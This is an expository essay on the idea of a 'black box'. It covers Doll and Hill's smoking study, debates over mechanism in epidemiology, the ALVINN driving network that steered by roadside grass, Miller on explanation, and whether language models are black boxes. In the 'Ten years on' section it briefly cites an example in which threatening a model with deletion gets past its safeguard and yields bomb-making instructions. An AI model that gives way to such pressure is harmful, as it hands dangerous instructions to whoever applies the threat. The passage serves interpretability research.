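Nearly all the men smoked, so the percentages look unimpressive: 99.7% of those with lung cancer and 95.8% of the controls. The odds ratio makes the difference easier to see. Among the men with lung cancer, the odds of being a smoker were 647/2 = 323.5. Among the controls they were 622/27 = 23.0. The odds ratio is therefore

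323.5 / 23.0 ≈ 14.

For women, the same calculation gives (41/19) / (28/32) ≈ 2.5. Doll and Hill noted that most women old enough to get the disease had never smoked or had only recently started.

The table does not give a smoker's risk of lung cancer, because the researchers chose one control for each patient. Of the 1,269 male smokers in it, 647 (51%) had the disease. With two similar controls per patient, the figure would have been 34%. The odds ratio would still have been 14, and for a rare disease the odds ratio is close to smokers' risk divided by non-smokers' risk.

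The odds ratio of 14 depends heavily on there being only two non-smokers among the lung cancer patients. With four, it would have been 7. A standard approximation, which ignores the pairing of patients, gives a 95% confidence interval from about 3 to 59. Later studies narrowed the range. *Two Surgeon General's reports on smoking and cancer*, a historical study, gives a summary odds ratio of 5.43 for the 25 case-control studies in the US Surgeon General's 1964 report. The report itself combined only the seven studies that had followed smokers and non-smokers over time, and found that smokers died of lung cancer at 10.8 times the rate of non-smokers.

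The amount smoked mattered too. These are the figures for men, with pipe tobacco converted into cigarettes and each odds ratio calculated against the non-smokers:

| Cigarettes a day | Lung cancer | No cancer | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 27 | 1 |
| 1–4 | 33 | 55 | 8 |
| 5–14 | 250 | 293 | 12 |
| 15–24 | 196 | 190 | 14 |
| 25–49 | 136 | 71 | 26 |
| 50 or more | 32 | 13 | 33 |

The two non-smokers affect every odds ratio in the last column, but the trend among smokers doesn't depend on them. The lightest smokers included fewer cancer patients than controls, while the heaviest included more than twice as many cancer patients as controls.

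### Ruling out other explanations

The almoners nearly always knew which cancer a patient was supposed to have, so they might have questioned lung patients more closely about smoking. Doll and Hill could check for this because the almoners had interviewed 209 patients in the mistaken belief that they had lung cancer. If the almoners' expectations had inflated the answers, these patients should have looked like heavy smokers. Sixteen of them reported smoking 25 or more cigarettes a day, compared with about 21 expected from the habits of the other patients without lung cancer.

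An association can be real without the exposure causing the disease. Doll and Hill rejected the idea that lung cancer makes people smoke, because the patients had started smoking before they had symptoms. They also considered a common cause of both, but could not think of one that would lead people to smoke and then give them lung cancer 20 to 50 years later.

That is a weak reason, since other people might think of one. The statistician Ronald Fisher later suggested that some people's genes might incline them both to smoke and to develop lung cancer. Another statistician, Jerome Cornfield, showed in 1959 how much such a trait would have to explain. Suppose smoking is harmless and the trait multiplies the risk of lung cancer by k. If a fraction p of smokers and a fraction q of non-smokers have the trait, the ratio of their risks is

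(1 + (k − 1)p) / (1 + (k − 1)q).

When p is larger than q, this ratio is always less than p/q, however large k is. To produce a ratio of 10.8, the trait would have to be more than 10.8 times as common among smokers as among non-smokers. If 5% of non-smokers had it, more than 54% of smokers would need it. If 10% of non-smokers had it, the ratio could not reach 10.8 even if every smoker had it. The argument limits what could be in the box without anyone opening it, much as measurements at the terminals can show that a sealed circuit contains more than resistors.

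### From smoke to a damaged gene

Doll and Hill concluded that smoking was an important factor in causing lung cancer, but they wrote that "we have no evidence" about the carcinogen, the substance that causes the cancer. The only carcinogen anyone had found in tobacco smoke was arsenic, which might have come from insecticides sprayed on the crop. So they did not know whether the harmful substance was in the tobacco itself or was something farmers had put on it.

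Doll and Hill also could not explain one of their own results. Of the smokers with lung cancer, 61.6% said they inhaled, compared with 67.2% of the smokers among the controls, although smoke should do more harm to people who inhale it. Doll and Hill accepted the finding for the time being and suggested waiting until somebody had determined the size of the smoke particles that carry the carcinogen.

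In 1996 Mikhail Denissenko, Gerd Pfeifer and colleagues identified part of the mechanism by which smoking causes lung cancer. Tobacco smoke contains benzo[a]pyrene, which the body converts into a compound that binds to DNA. The researchers exposed human cells to this compound and mapped where it bound in p53, a gene that helps stop damaged cells from multiplying. It bound most readily at several of the positions where p53 is often mutated in lung tumours. Benzo[a]pyrene forms when tobacco burns, so growing the crop without insecticide would not keep it out of the smoke.

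An experiment on cells can show how smoke could cause cancer, but not that it causes cancer this way in smokers. The match between the experimental results and the mutations in tumours makes it more likely that this is one of the ways it does. The experiment could not have shown how much smoking raises the risk, which epidemiologists already knew from patients.

### Is the box empty?

In 1994 the journal *Epidemiology* published an attack on this way of working and a defence of it. Petr Skrabanek, a Czech-born doctor, wrote the attack, "The Emptiness of the Black Box". He objected to a discipline that collects associations without explaining them. He had also written an essay asking whether risk-factor epidemiology, the search for exposures associated with a disease, was "Science or Non-science?".

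If researchers test 100 harmless exposures and accept any result that chance would produce at most 5% of the time, they can expect about five false alarms. *Shift work, cancer and "white-box" epidemiology* repeats the phrase "stabs in the dark" for studies designed with no mechanism in mind, or only a vague one. A proposed mechanism can help researchers decide what to measure and which results to take seriously.

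Savitz asked readers of *In Defense of Black Box Epidemiology* (1994) to imagine a study with accurate data, no selection bias and a risk that rises with the dose. He then varied what laboratory research had found about the exposure. In one version, experiments on animals and cells agree with the study, which may make a reader more confident in its findings, but the study is equally well done whatever the laboratory results.

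Sander Greenland and colleagues defended risk-factor epidemiology again in 2004, arguing that observed associations can provide valuable knowledge. In *When Can Risk-Factor Epidemiology Provide Reliable Tests?*, Mayo and Spanos (2004) agreed, but thought the harder questions were when and why associations do so. An association may not be genuine, and a genuine one may have several competing causal explanations. Mayo and Spanos noted that Greenland had concentrated on the second problem. Doll and Hill faced both, and their check on the almoners addressed the first.

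The philosopher Alex Broadbent goes further in *Inferring causation in epidemiology* (2011), rejecting the idea that a causal claim is justified only once someone has identified the mechanism. In the nineteenth century, John Snow connected cholera with the water supply by going from door to door, and Ignaz Semmelweis connected childbed fever in a Vienna hospital with the dirty hands of medical students. Many doctors resisted both claims because they could see no plausible mechanism. They did have a mechanism for the rival theory that bad air spread disease, but that theory was wrong.

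Snow and Semmelweis also had ideas about mechanisms, which scientists have since rejected. Broadbent points out that people still accept their conclusions, so those ideas can't be what justifies the conclusions today. Federica Russo and Jon Williamson argue, by contrast, that establishing a cause requires evidence of a mechanism as well as statistics. Broadbent replies that if nobody had discovered germs, this rule would let people keep dismissing Semmelweis no matter how many deaths hand disinfection prevented.

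Broadbent takes the claim that smoking causes lung cancer to mean that some mechanism connects them. A person can have good evidence for this without knowing what the mechanism is, just as the Turks knew for centuries that water makes raki cloudy. This seems the best answer to Skrabanek's title. Doll and Hill did not open the box, but it did contain a mechanism, and their evidence gave later researchers a reason to look for it.

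### What to do before the box is open

According to *Peto's paradox revisited*, the epidemiologist Richard Peto argued in 1984 that waiting to understand how a carcinogen works before trying to prevent the disease would take too long and let too many people die. For smoking, waiting for the p53 result would have taken 46 years. Over roughly the same period, many people acted without that result. Kinlen (2005), in *Sir Richard Doll, epidemiologist*, writes that 80% of British men smoked in 1950 and fewer than 30% did when Doll died in 2005. *Tobacco smoking and the British doctors' cohort* says the early findings of Doll's group had a large influence on the decline.

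Peto's argument is about how to act, while Skrabanek's is strongest as a complaint about poor explanation. Both can be right, because a table of odds ratios gives people good reason to stop smoking even though it explains little about how a tumour forms.

Some actions do require knowing the mechanism, though. Stopping smoking works whichever ingredient is to blame, because it removes everything in the smoke. But a manufacturer who wants to sell a safer cigarette has to know which ingredient to remove, and in 1950 might have spent years getting rid of arsenic. Knowing the mechanism also helps people apply a result to new circumstances. In Broadbent's example, knowing how paracetamol relieves pain helps to predict when it will do so.

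### Boxes inside boxes

In *Choosing a future for epidemiology*, Susser and Susser (1996) wanted to replace the black box with "Chinese boxes", which fit inside one another. In the talk that EpiMonitor reported, Mervyn Susser had listed the levels as molecules, cells, tissues and organs inside a person, and couples, families, nations and the globe outside. Each level adds its own variables and affects the others. He counted smoking and lung cancer among the early successes of the black-box approach, but thought the approach was faltering.

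Smoking illustrates his point. Benzo[a]pyrene acts at the level of molecules, and Doll and Hill compared individuals. They also mentioned that the government had raised the duty on tobacco so sharply in 1947 that many people cut down, often only for a few months. The tax acted at the level of the nation, and neither the chemistry of p53 nor a comparison of smokers with non-smokers would show how it affected the number of smokers.

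The Sussers' proposal to study nested levels therefore differs from a demand to open the box and look at the cells. In *Does risk factor epidemiology put epidemiology at risk?* (1998), Mervyn Susser predicted that molecular research and global data systems would split epidemiology into separate disciplines unless something held it together. Nested levels could hold the field together, though they would not tell a researcher which level matters for a given disease. Smoking can be studied at levels ranging from the p53 gene to the tobacco tax, and a chemist looking for the carcinogen needs to know about different levels than a finance minister setting the tax.

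### Hanson's three stages

According to *Understanding XAI Through the Philosopher's Lens* (Mattioli, Cinà and Pelillo, 2024), the philosopher Norwood Russell Hanson described three stages in the development of a theory. At the black-box stage, a theory works like an algorithm with hidden internals. At the grey-box stage, scientists can see some of the structure, and at the glass-box stage they can see it clearly.

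Smoking fits the first two stages well. The dose table from 1950 can serve as an algorithm that takes 30 cigarettes a day as input and gives an odds ratio of 26. The p53 result revealed some of the structure behind the table, so the box became grey. It is still not a glass box, because one chemical binding to one gene doesn't explain why the ratio is 26 instead of 10, or why only some heavy smokers get lung cancer.

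Other theories have not followed Hanson's order. Doctors who blamed cholera on bad air started with a mechanism they thought they understood, and they had to give it up. Research on shift work and cancer also began with proposed mechanisms, such as light at night suppressing the hormone melatonin. Animal experiments support some of these, but epidemiologists still need to find out whether night workers get cancer more often and, if so, whether the work is the cause.

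## A neural network that learned to drive: Castelvecchi (2016) and Miller (2018)

In 1991 Dean Pomerleau, a robotics student at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, was testing a computer system he had built to steer a vehicle when the vehicle nearly crashed at a bridge. Unlike researchers who study shift work and cancer, who cannot see the mechanism they are looking for, Pomerleau could read every number in his system, but he still couldn't tell from those numbers what had gone wrong.

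*Can we open the black box of AI?* (Castelvecchi, 2016) begins with this incident. Nature published the article in October 2016, and Scientific American reprinted it. People sometimes cite it, or a paper on explanation by the computer scientist Tim Miller, as a reference for "black box" in AI.

### From a camera image to a steering direction

Pomerleau called his system ALVINN, short for Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network. A neural network is a program made of simple, connected units arranged in layers. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next.

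In a version from around 1990, the computer reduced each camera image to 30 × 32 pixels, which gave the network 960 inputs. Every input fed into each of five "hidden" units, which are simply units between the input and the output. With x_i for the value of pixel i, hidden unit j calculated

h_j = f(b_j + Σ_i w_ji x_i).

Here w_ji is the weight of the connection from pixel i, b_j is a constant and f squeezes the sum into a fixed range. The five results then went to 30 output units, which stood for steering directions from sharp left to sharp right. Output unit k did the same kind of calculation with its own weights:

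y_k = f(c_k + Σ_j v_kj h_j).

The computer found the most active output unit and steered towards the centre of the "hill" of activity around it. If units 14, 15 and 16 had activities of 0.2, 0.8 and 0.6, for example, the direction would be

(14 × 0.2 + 15 × 0.8 + 16 × 0.6) / (0.2 + 0.8 + 0.6) = 15.25,

which is slightly to the right of direction 15.

If the constants count as weights, this network had 5 × 961 + 30 × 6 = 4,985 weights, which would fit on a few pages. *ALVINN*, a set of lecture slides from Interactive Systems Labs, gives 3,994 for a version with four hidden units.

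Pomerleau set the network's weights by training it rather than choosing them himself. *ALVINN* (Pomerleau, 1989) describes training an early version on simulated pictures of roads. *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (Pomerleau, 1990) describes a quicker method, in which the network learned from a human driver in under five minutes. For each image, the computer compared the network's output with what the driver did, then adjusted every weight slightly to reduce the error, a procedure called back-propagation. According to VisionBib's bibliography *CMU Road Followers, ALVINN YARF MANIAC*, the system drove on real highways in light traffic at 55 miles per hour.

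In the 1989 paper, Pomerleau reported that the network's learned representations differed "dramatically" with the training conditions. He saw this as promising, because a network could adapt to the road it was on. The variation also meant he couldn't know in advance which features of the scene a newly trained network would rely on.

### The swerve

On each trip Pomerleau drove for a few minutes to train the network, then let it steer. Castelvecchi writes that the vehicle was a Humvee but later calls the system "van-mounted", and Pomerleau's 1990 paper describes a modified Chevy van. The network steered well until the vehicle approached a bridge and suddenly swerved to one side. Pomerleau grabbed the wheel just in time.

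Pomerleau told Castelvecchi that part of his thesis, *Neural Network Perception for Mobile Robot Guidance* (Pomerleau, February 1992), was "to open up the black box". He extensively tested how the network responded to different images and found that it had been using the grass at the roadside to judge the road's direction, and that the bridge had confused it.

An invented example shows how this could have escaped notice. Suppose the camera sees only a row of five patches. One rule steers towards the middle of the road surface. Another compares the two left-hand patches with the two right-hand ones and steers away from the side with more grass.

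| What the camera sees | Follow the road surface | Compare the grass |
|---|---|---|
| grass, road, road, road, grass | straight on | straight on |
| grass, grass, road, road, road | right | right |
| road, road, road, grass, grass | left | left |
| railing, road, road, road, grass | straight on | left |

The last row is the start of a bridge, where a railing has replaced the grass on the left only. Castelvecchi does not explain how the real bridge produced the swerve, and the real network was surely less tidy than either rule. But both rules fit everything that happened on ordinary roads, so nobody could tell from a good driving record which one the network was following. Moore's observer had the same difficulty with the toggle and the staircase timer.

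Pomerleau found the answer by varying the inputs and watching the outputs, much as Ashby's engineer would have done with a sealed box. He called this opening the box, but someone without access to the weights could also have run the tests Castelvecchi describes. Reading the weights alone would have helped less, because a single weight between a pixel and a hidden unit doesn't show whether it relates to grass, and its effect on the steering depends on many other weights.

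Programmers already knew about the problem. *Neural Nets Tell Why*, a magazine article from April 1991, compares neural networks with expert systems, which store their knowledge as rules. A user can ask an expert system which rules led to its conclusion, but a neural network contains only numerical weights. The article recommends sensitivity analysis, which measures how the inputs affect the output.

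Pomerleau also studied what happens inside neural networks. *What's hidden in the hidden units?* (Touretzky and Pomerleau, 1989) appeared in a computer magazine two years before the swerve, and *Understanding Neural Network Internal Representations through Hidden Unit Sensitivity Analysis* (Pomerleau and Touretzky, 1993) came out afterwards. Researchers could also draw diagrams of a network's weights. According to Shultz and Elman, these occasionally gave interesting insights, but often their most notable features were their complexity and how much they varied between networks that had learned the same task. Even a correct reading of one network might therefore not apply to another.

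### Where the information is

Castelvecchi never defines "black box". He is writing journalism and uses the phrase as a metaphor his readers will recognise. Readers have to work out what he means by it from his examples.

The networks in these examples are hard to understand because their information is spread over many connections, not because anyone is keeping a secret. The researchers Castelvecchi interviews build networks or study ones they can inspect. Pierre Baldi, a machine-learning researcher, gives the example of how the brain stores a phone number. He says the first digit is probably stored in a bunch of synapses, probably not far from the other digits. A conventional database keeps the number in a specific location, where a programmer can find and delete it. Pomerleau probably couldn't have stopped ALVINN from steering by the grass by deleting a single weight. He would have had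 to train it again with pictures of roads without grass.

Jeff Clune, a computer scientist, tells Castelvecchi that people make these networks but understand them no better than they understand the brain. Fields similarly describes a stock market as a black box for an observer who knows only its past and current prices, and adds that it remains one even for somebody standing on the trading floor.

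Baldi thinks scientists should worry less about this, because they trust their brains all the time without knowing how brains work. He is right that trust doesn't always require understanding, but people have a lot of experience with other people's brains, including how they fail. Human drivers get tired and distracted, but they don't usually turn off a road because the grass beside it has ended. Pomerleau's experience with his network was limited to short test drives, which had not prepared him for the bridge.

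A human driver can also give a reason. The mathematician Stéphane Mallat points out in the article that a doctor will give some reasons for a diagnosis, yet it takes 20 years to make a good doctor because the information isn't in books. This partly supports Baldi, since the doctor's stated reasons leave out much of what led to the diagnosis.

### Mammograms, stripes and pendulums

Andrea Vedaldi, another computer scientist, gave Castelvecchi an imaginary case. Researchers train a network on old mammograms, each labelled according to whether the woman later developed breast cancer. The network then flags the tissue of an apparently healthy woman. It may have detected a marker of cancer that no doctor knows about, but its output doesn't show what the marker is. She would have to decide about preventive surgery without knowing her risk factor, even if the network's predictions were very accurate.

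Her position is worse than that of a smoker in 1950. Doll and Hill didn't know how smoking caused lung cancer, but they could name the exposure, so a smoker knew what to give up. The woman has only a prediction, so she doesn't know of anything she could change except her own body.

The cancer network was hypothetical, but Vedaldi's group studied existing image networks, essentially by running training algorithms in reverse. They tried to reconstruct the images that had produced a trained network's responses, which helped to show how the network represented various features. Castelvecchi compares this to finding out which part of a mammogram the hypothetical network had used as a marker of cancer. Researchers at Google did something similar with a program called Deep Dream, which alters a picture to strengthen the response of one chosen unit. If the unit responds to birds, birds appear all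 over the picture.

In 2014, Clune's team used related techniques and found that networks were easy to fool. A network might classify wiggly lines as a starfish, or black and yellow stripes as a school bus. The same patterns fooled networks trained on different data. Clune feared that hackers could use this weakness to send a self-driving car into a billboard.

Relying on the stripes and relying on the grass seem to be the same kind of mistake. School buses in photographs are usually black and yellow, and country roads usually have grass beside them, so a network can do well by responding to those features instead of to the bus or the road itself. More tests on ordinary photographs or roads wouldn't reveal this. A tester has to find a case where the object and the feature don't appear together, and Pomerleau found his by accident.

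Some researchers preferred methods that give readable results. In 2009 Hod Lipson, a roboticist, and Michael Schmidt, a computational biologist, introduced Eureqa, a program that starts with random combinations of mathematical parts such as +, −, sine and cosine. It changes them by trial and error until it has formulas that describe the data well, then proposes experiments to test them. Eureqa rediscovered laws of Newtonian physics from the motion of pendulums. Lipson says that its models usually have a dozen parameters, while a neural network has millions.

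The number of parameters is only part of the difference. ALVINN had about 5,000, and its builder still had to run extensive tests to learn about the grass. A physicist can read one of Eureqa's formulas because it relates quantities she already has names for, such as an angle and a speed, whereas ALVINN's inputs were pixels. Castelvecchi reports a similar objection from computer scientists, who say that transparent methods may work well when somebody has already described the problem as a set of abstract facts, but are not as good at extracting facts from raw data. Finding a road in a camera image requires extracting facts from raw data, so Eureqa could not readily have replaced ALVINN.

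### Ten years on

Castelvecchi wrote that AI researchers were responding to the problem with "the equivalent of neuroscience". Part of that effort has become mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal parts produce its behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, still lists the failure to reveal a mechanism as a basic limitation of tests from outside. In its example, a tester finds that threatening a language model with deletion makes it give instructions for building a bomb, despite a safeguard. The tester learns that the safeguard fails, but not why, which components were responsible or how to improve the system.

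This is a little too pessimistic about what tests can do. By varying the images, Pomerleau learned which part of the scene affected the steering, and that was enough to suggest a remedy. The survey's point applies better to the limits of his tests. Because he didn't know how the hidden units worked together, he couldn't rule out that the network also depended on something else, such as the shadows of trees.

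Clune's comparison with the brain is probably too gloomy now, because researchers have a range of techniques for examining networks from inside. But having the weights is still different from understanding them. Lipson also predicted that it would be difficult for computers to explain things to people, and compared the task to "explaining Shakespeare to a dog". Language models now write fluent reasons for their answers, but those reasons may not describe the calculation that produced the answer. Miller distinguishes an explanation of how a system reached its decision from a justification, which gives reasons why the decision is good and may leave out how the system reached it.

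### Which Miller?

The work cited as Miller (2018) is most likely Miller (2017), *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a preprint that Miller, then at the University of Melbourne, revised in August 2018. The journal version, Miller (2019), is in an issue dated February 2019, but one publication index dates it 27 October 2018, which may be why it is also cited as Miller (2018).

Another candidate is the abstract of a talk that Miller gave under the same title, published in the workshop proceedings *Interaction Design for Explainable AI* (2018). The abstract is two paragraphs long and does not mention black boxes.

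Miller doesn't define "black box" in the revised preprint. The phrase appears only once, in the list of references, as part of the title of a news article, "Cracking open the black box of AI", which he cites to show that explainable AI has reached the popular press.

Miller does define interpretability, borrowing from Or Biran and Courtenay Cotton, as "the degree to which an observer can understand the cause of a decision". Like Humphreys's and Beisbart's accounts of opacity, this definition refers to an observer and allows for degrees. But it concerns what the observer understands about a decision, and does not mention a system known only by its inputs and outputs.

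Miller writes about how people explain things to each other. He surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science because he thought AI researchers were relying on their own intuitions about what makes a good explanation. He borrows the phrase "the inmates running the asylum" from the software designer Alan Cooper to argue that the experts who understand a system best are badly placed to judge what a lay user will find helpful.

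### Why left and not straight on?

Above all, Miller stresses the finding that explanations are contrastive. People who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened instead of something else. Following the philosopher Peter Lipton, he calls the event that happened the "fact" and the alternative the "foil".

In one of Miller's examples, somebody asks why Elizabeth opened the door. "Because she was hot" is a good answer if the foil is leaving the door closed, but a poor one if the foil is turning on the air conditioning, because being hot would also have been a reason to do that.

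Castelvecchi doesn't mention which way the vehicle swerved, but suppose it went left, as in the invented example. A passenger asks why it turned left instead of going straight. According to Lipton, the answer has to cite a cause of the left turn that has no counterpart in the case where the vehicle goes straight. An ordinary stretch of road had grass on both sides, but at the bridge there was grass only on the right, and that difference answers her question.

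The weights do not answer it, although they were certainly among the causes. The same 4,985 weights kept the vehicle straight on every stretch before the bridge, so citing them is like saying that Elizabeth was hot. Other questions about the swerve have other answers. Miller reports a classification by Jeroen Van Bouwel and Erik Weber, who distinguish contrasts between properties, between times and between objects:

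| Contrast | Question about the swerve | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Properties | Why did it turn left and not go straight on? | There was grass on the right only. |
| Times | Why did it swerve at the bridge after steering well until then? | The earlier road had grass on both sides. |
| Objects | Why did it swerve when a human driver would have gone straight on? | A human follows the road surface, and the network followed the grass. |

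The weights do matter when the network is compared with a human driver, because they are one of the differences between the two. A fuller answer would also mention the training drives, which did nothing to correct the network's reliance on grass.

Lipton argues that contrastive questions are generally easier to answer than a plain "Why did it turn left?", which calls for a complete account of the causes. To answer a contrastive question, an explainer can ignore everything that the fact and the foil have in common. This helps anyone who has to explain an opaque system. For example, Pomerleau could answer the passenger's question without knowing which hidden units responded to grass, or how.

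People often leave the foil unstated. If there was a river on the left and a field on the right, the passenger who asks "Why left?" may want to know why the vehicle didn't turn right. Miller suggests that a system could ask for the foil, or guess it by assuming that the person expected what normally happens.

### One cause out of thirty

People also select which causes to mention when they explain an event. The psychologist Denis Hilton drew the causal chain for a story a few paragraphs long, in which a Mr Jones dies in a car accident. The chain contained more than 20 events and 30 causes, but someone who explains the accident will name one or two.

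People prefer to explain an event by citing what was abnormal. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to complete a sentence beginning "if only" after reading about a Mr Jones. Those who had read that he took an unusual route home tended to change the route, and those who had read that he left work early tended to change the time. Similarly, "faulty seals" seems a better explanation of the 1986 Challenger disaster than "oxygen in the atmosphere" because, although both were necessary, oxygen is present at every launch.

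What counts as abnormal depends on who is judging. A passenger finds it unusual that the bridge has no grass. An engineer who knows that bridges rarely have grass may find it unusual that anyone let a network cross one when it had never seen a bridge in training.

Miller found that statistics explain less than causes do. A student who asks why she got 50% in an exam will not be satisfied to hear that most students got about 50%. If further tests had shown ALVINN swerving at nine bridges out of ten, the passenger still wouldn't know why it swerved, but would have good reason to take the wheel before the next bridge. The table of odds ratios for smoking was useful in the same way.

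Some of these preferences mislead people. Miller describes experiments in which Tania Lombrozo asked participants to explain a patient's symptoms, either with one disease that accounted for all of them or with a combination of separate diseases. People tended to choose the single disease even when they had figures showing that the combination was more likely, and they switched only when it was much more likely.

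A finding like this describes which explanations people accept, and it would be a mistake to treat it as advice on what to tell them. Miller comes close to doing so when he writes that a less likely but more convincing explanation may sometimes be better if a system's goal is to win trust. This would serve the passenger badly. If somebody told her that ALVINN had swerved to avoid a pothole, she might find the story simple and reassuring, and she would not expect the car to swerve at the next bridge.

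### The engineer and the passenger

Explanations are also social, in that the explainer adapts them to what the listener already knows. In an experiment by Ben Slugoski and colleagues, participants read a police report about George, who faced an assault charge after a school fight. They then explained the assault to someone who already knew about either George or the circumstances of the fight, and chose causes they thought that person hadn't heard.

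Now suppose that after his tests Pomerleau gives the passenger a printout of the weights, along with every test image and the network's response to it. She has the same material he has, but the box is open only to him, at least as far as the swerve is concerned, because he knows which images matter and what they have in common. Miller would call the printout causal attribution at best. He doubts that a lay user could interpret a system's chain of causes, however it was presented.

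The extra material could even get in the way. Philip Tetlock and Richard Boettger asked people to predict the grades of a student called David, who studied either 3 or 31 hours a week. The predictions became less extreme when the researchers added irrelevant details about David, as if the details had diluted the one relevant fact. In a later study, the effect disappeared when participants learned that the details had been picked at random, which suggests that people normally assume they are told things for a reason.

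Telling the passenger in one sentence that the network steers by the grass on both sides of the road, and that the grass on the left had stopped, would help her more than the printout. In a chapter for general readers, Miller connects understanding a decision with knowing how to change the inputs to get a different answer. The passenger now knows this, and can guess that a road with a car park along one side might cause trouble too. But she has to trust Pomerleau's explanation, since she can't check it without doing the tests or learning how to read them.

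Miller underestimates how hard it can be for an engineer to find the causes of a system's decision. He writes that identifying them is in many cases the easiest part of the problem, because they are well understood and the system has access to them. That is plausible for his main example, an imaginary program that sorts pictures of spiders, beetles, bees and flies by counting legs, eyes and wings, because the program can report that it counted eight legs. But Pomerleau had to test ALVINN extensively to find the cause, which anyone could then explain in a sentence. Miller acknowledges elsewhere that neural networks are uninterpretable and that researchers approximate them with simpler models, but most of his paper is about what to do once the causes are known.

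### What the two texts can support

Castelvecchi can be cited as evidence that researchers in 2016 used the phrase "black box" for neural networks, and that people who built them often couldn't tell how the networks reached their answers. Neither he nor Miller defines a black box as a system whose inputs and outputs can be observed but whose mechanism is hidden. Castelvecchi is also an awkward source for the idea that the inside is inaccessible, because Pomerleau could inspect all of his network.

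*Inspect, Understand, Overcome* (2021), a survey of methods for AI safety, notes that people often call neural networks black boxes because nobody completely understands their internal operations, but it reserves the term for models that a person can only query. Castelvecchi's article supports the wider usage and has little to do with the narrower one.

Miller supports neither. He is a good source on what people want from an explanation, and *On the Explainability of Vision-Language Models in Art History* (2026) cites him for the claim that explanations are contrastive, selective and social.

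Wiener's footnote and the work of Fields both define "black box", and AI researchers such as Riccardo Guidotti and Cynthia Rudin have offered their own definitions. Mattioli and colleagues say the metaphor conveys that a system is in some sense closed, with internal workings that outsiders cannot examine. That fits the situation of a passenger who has never seen the network much better than that of Pomerleau, who had built it.

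## Language models with withheld weights and with published weights

ALVINN's passenger could not see the network's weights, while Pomerleau could see all of them but still had to run tests to find out about the grass. Users of large language models can now be in either position, depending on the model. OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. According to its launch announcement, people use the model through ChatGPT or a programming interface, so they send text to OpenAI's computers and get text back, while the company keeps the weights. In the same month, the Chinese company Xiaomi released MiMo-V2.6-Pro, which VentureBeat described as an open-weights model. Anyone with enough hardware can download its weights and run it.

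GPT-6 Astra is a black box to its customers because they have only query access, meaning they can submit inputs and read outputs. It is not a black box in that sense to the OpenAI engineers who work on the weights. Someone who downloads MiMo-V2.6-Pro can read its weights, as Pomerleau could read ALVINN's, but the file contains vastly more numbers than ALVINN's 4,985. Whether the model is still a black box to that person depends on the definition.

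### Definitions that cover both models

Moreira, Chou and colleagues (2020), in *An Interpretable Probabilistic Approach for Demystifying Black-box Predictive Models*, define a black box predictor as an opaque model whose internals are unknown to the observer, or known but "not understandable by humans". PHG Foundation's *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2020), a health-policy report, quotes almost the same words. Astra qualifies because its customers don't know its internals, and MiMo qualifies because its internals are known but nobody understands them well. The first part of the definition refers to a particular observer, and the second to humans in general.

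Cynthia Rudin defines a black box as a model that is either proprietary or too complicated for any human to understand. Sokol and Flach took their two sources of opaqueness from her. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she argued that people should build models they can interpret instead of trying to explain ones they can't. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) repeats her definition and expresses doubt that high-stakes decisions ever require a black box.

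Burrell (2016), in *How the machine 'thinks'*, distinguished three forms of opacity. A company or state may keep an algorithm secret, the observer may lack the technical training to read it, or the algorithm may work at a scale and in a way that even trained readers cannot follow. The other definitions do not include the second form. A programming course would help a lawyer who downloads MiMo-V2.6-Pro to run it, but would not enable her to follow the calculation behind an answer, because trained programmers cannot follow it either.

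*A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018) uses "black box" in two ways. In the abstract, it means a system that hides its internal logic from the user. In the formal part, it means a predictor whose reasoning humans can't understand and whose output gives no clue to that reasoning. A secret credit formula simple enough for a customer to calculate on paper fits the first definition but not the second.

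Security researchers and software testers use a narrower definition based only on access, as does *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024). A person with black-box access can design inputs, submit them and analyse the outputs. By this definition, MiMo-V2.6-Pro is not a black box to anyone who has downloaded it, even if they don't understand how it works.

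| Source | GPT-6 Astra, for a customer | MiMo-V2.6-Pro, for someone with the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Moreira and colleagues | Black box: internals unknown | Black box: internals known but not understandable |
| Rudin | Black box: proprietary and too complicated | Black box: too complicated |
| Burrell, on opacity | Secrecy and scale, perhaps also lack of training | Scale, perhaps also lack of training |
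| Casper and colleagues | Black box: query access only | White box |

If someone calls a language model a black box but would no longer do so if its weights were published, they are talking about access. The company that owns the model could solve that problem by releasing the weights.

### A network small enough to read

Reading weights is not always hopeless. This network has two inputs, x1 and x2, two hidden units and one output:

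h1 = max(0, x1 + x2)

h2 = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1)

y = h1 − 2h2

The expression max(0, …) turns any negative number into zero. All four weights from the inputs to the hidden units are 1. The second hidden unit also has a constant of −1, and the weights from the hidden units to the output are 1 and −2. If each input is 0 or 1, there are four cases:

| x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
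| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

h1 is the number of inputs that are 1, and h2 is 0 unless both are. The output is h1, minus 2 if both inputs are 1, so the network gives 1 when exactly one input is 1 and 0 otherwise. A reader can also use this to predict the effect of a change. Without h2, the output when both inputs are 1 would be 2 instead of 0, and the other three outputs would stay the same.

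Another network gives the same four outputs in a different way:

g1 = max(0, x1 − x2)

g2 = max(0, x2 − x1)

y = g1 + g2

The comparing network calculates how far apart the inputs are. An observer who may submit only 0s and 1s can't distinguish the two networks, just as nobody can tell the T from the triangle by measuring voltages. If she may also submit 0.5 for both inputs, she can tell them apart, because the counting network gives 1 and the comparing network gives 0. Someone with the weights can see the difference without running either network.

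The example also illustrates what Guidotti and colleagues call fidelity. Researchers often try to explain a black box by building a simple model that imitates it. Fidelity measures how often the imitation's outputs match the box's, whereas accuracy measures how often a model's outputs match the correct answers. Suppose an observer guesses that the counting network gives 1 whenever at least one input is 1. Her rule matches the network in three cases out of four, so its fidelity is 75%. If her test data happen to omit the case where both inputs are 1, she will measure a fidelity of 100% for an explanation that is clear but wrong.

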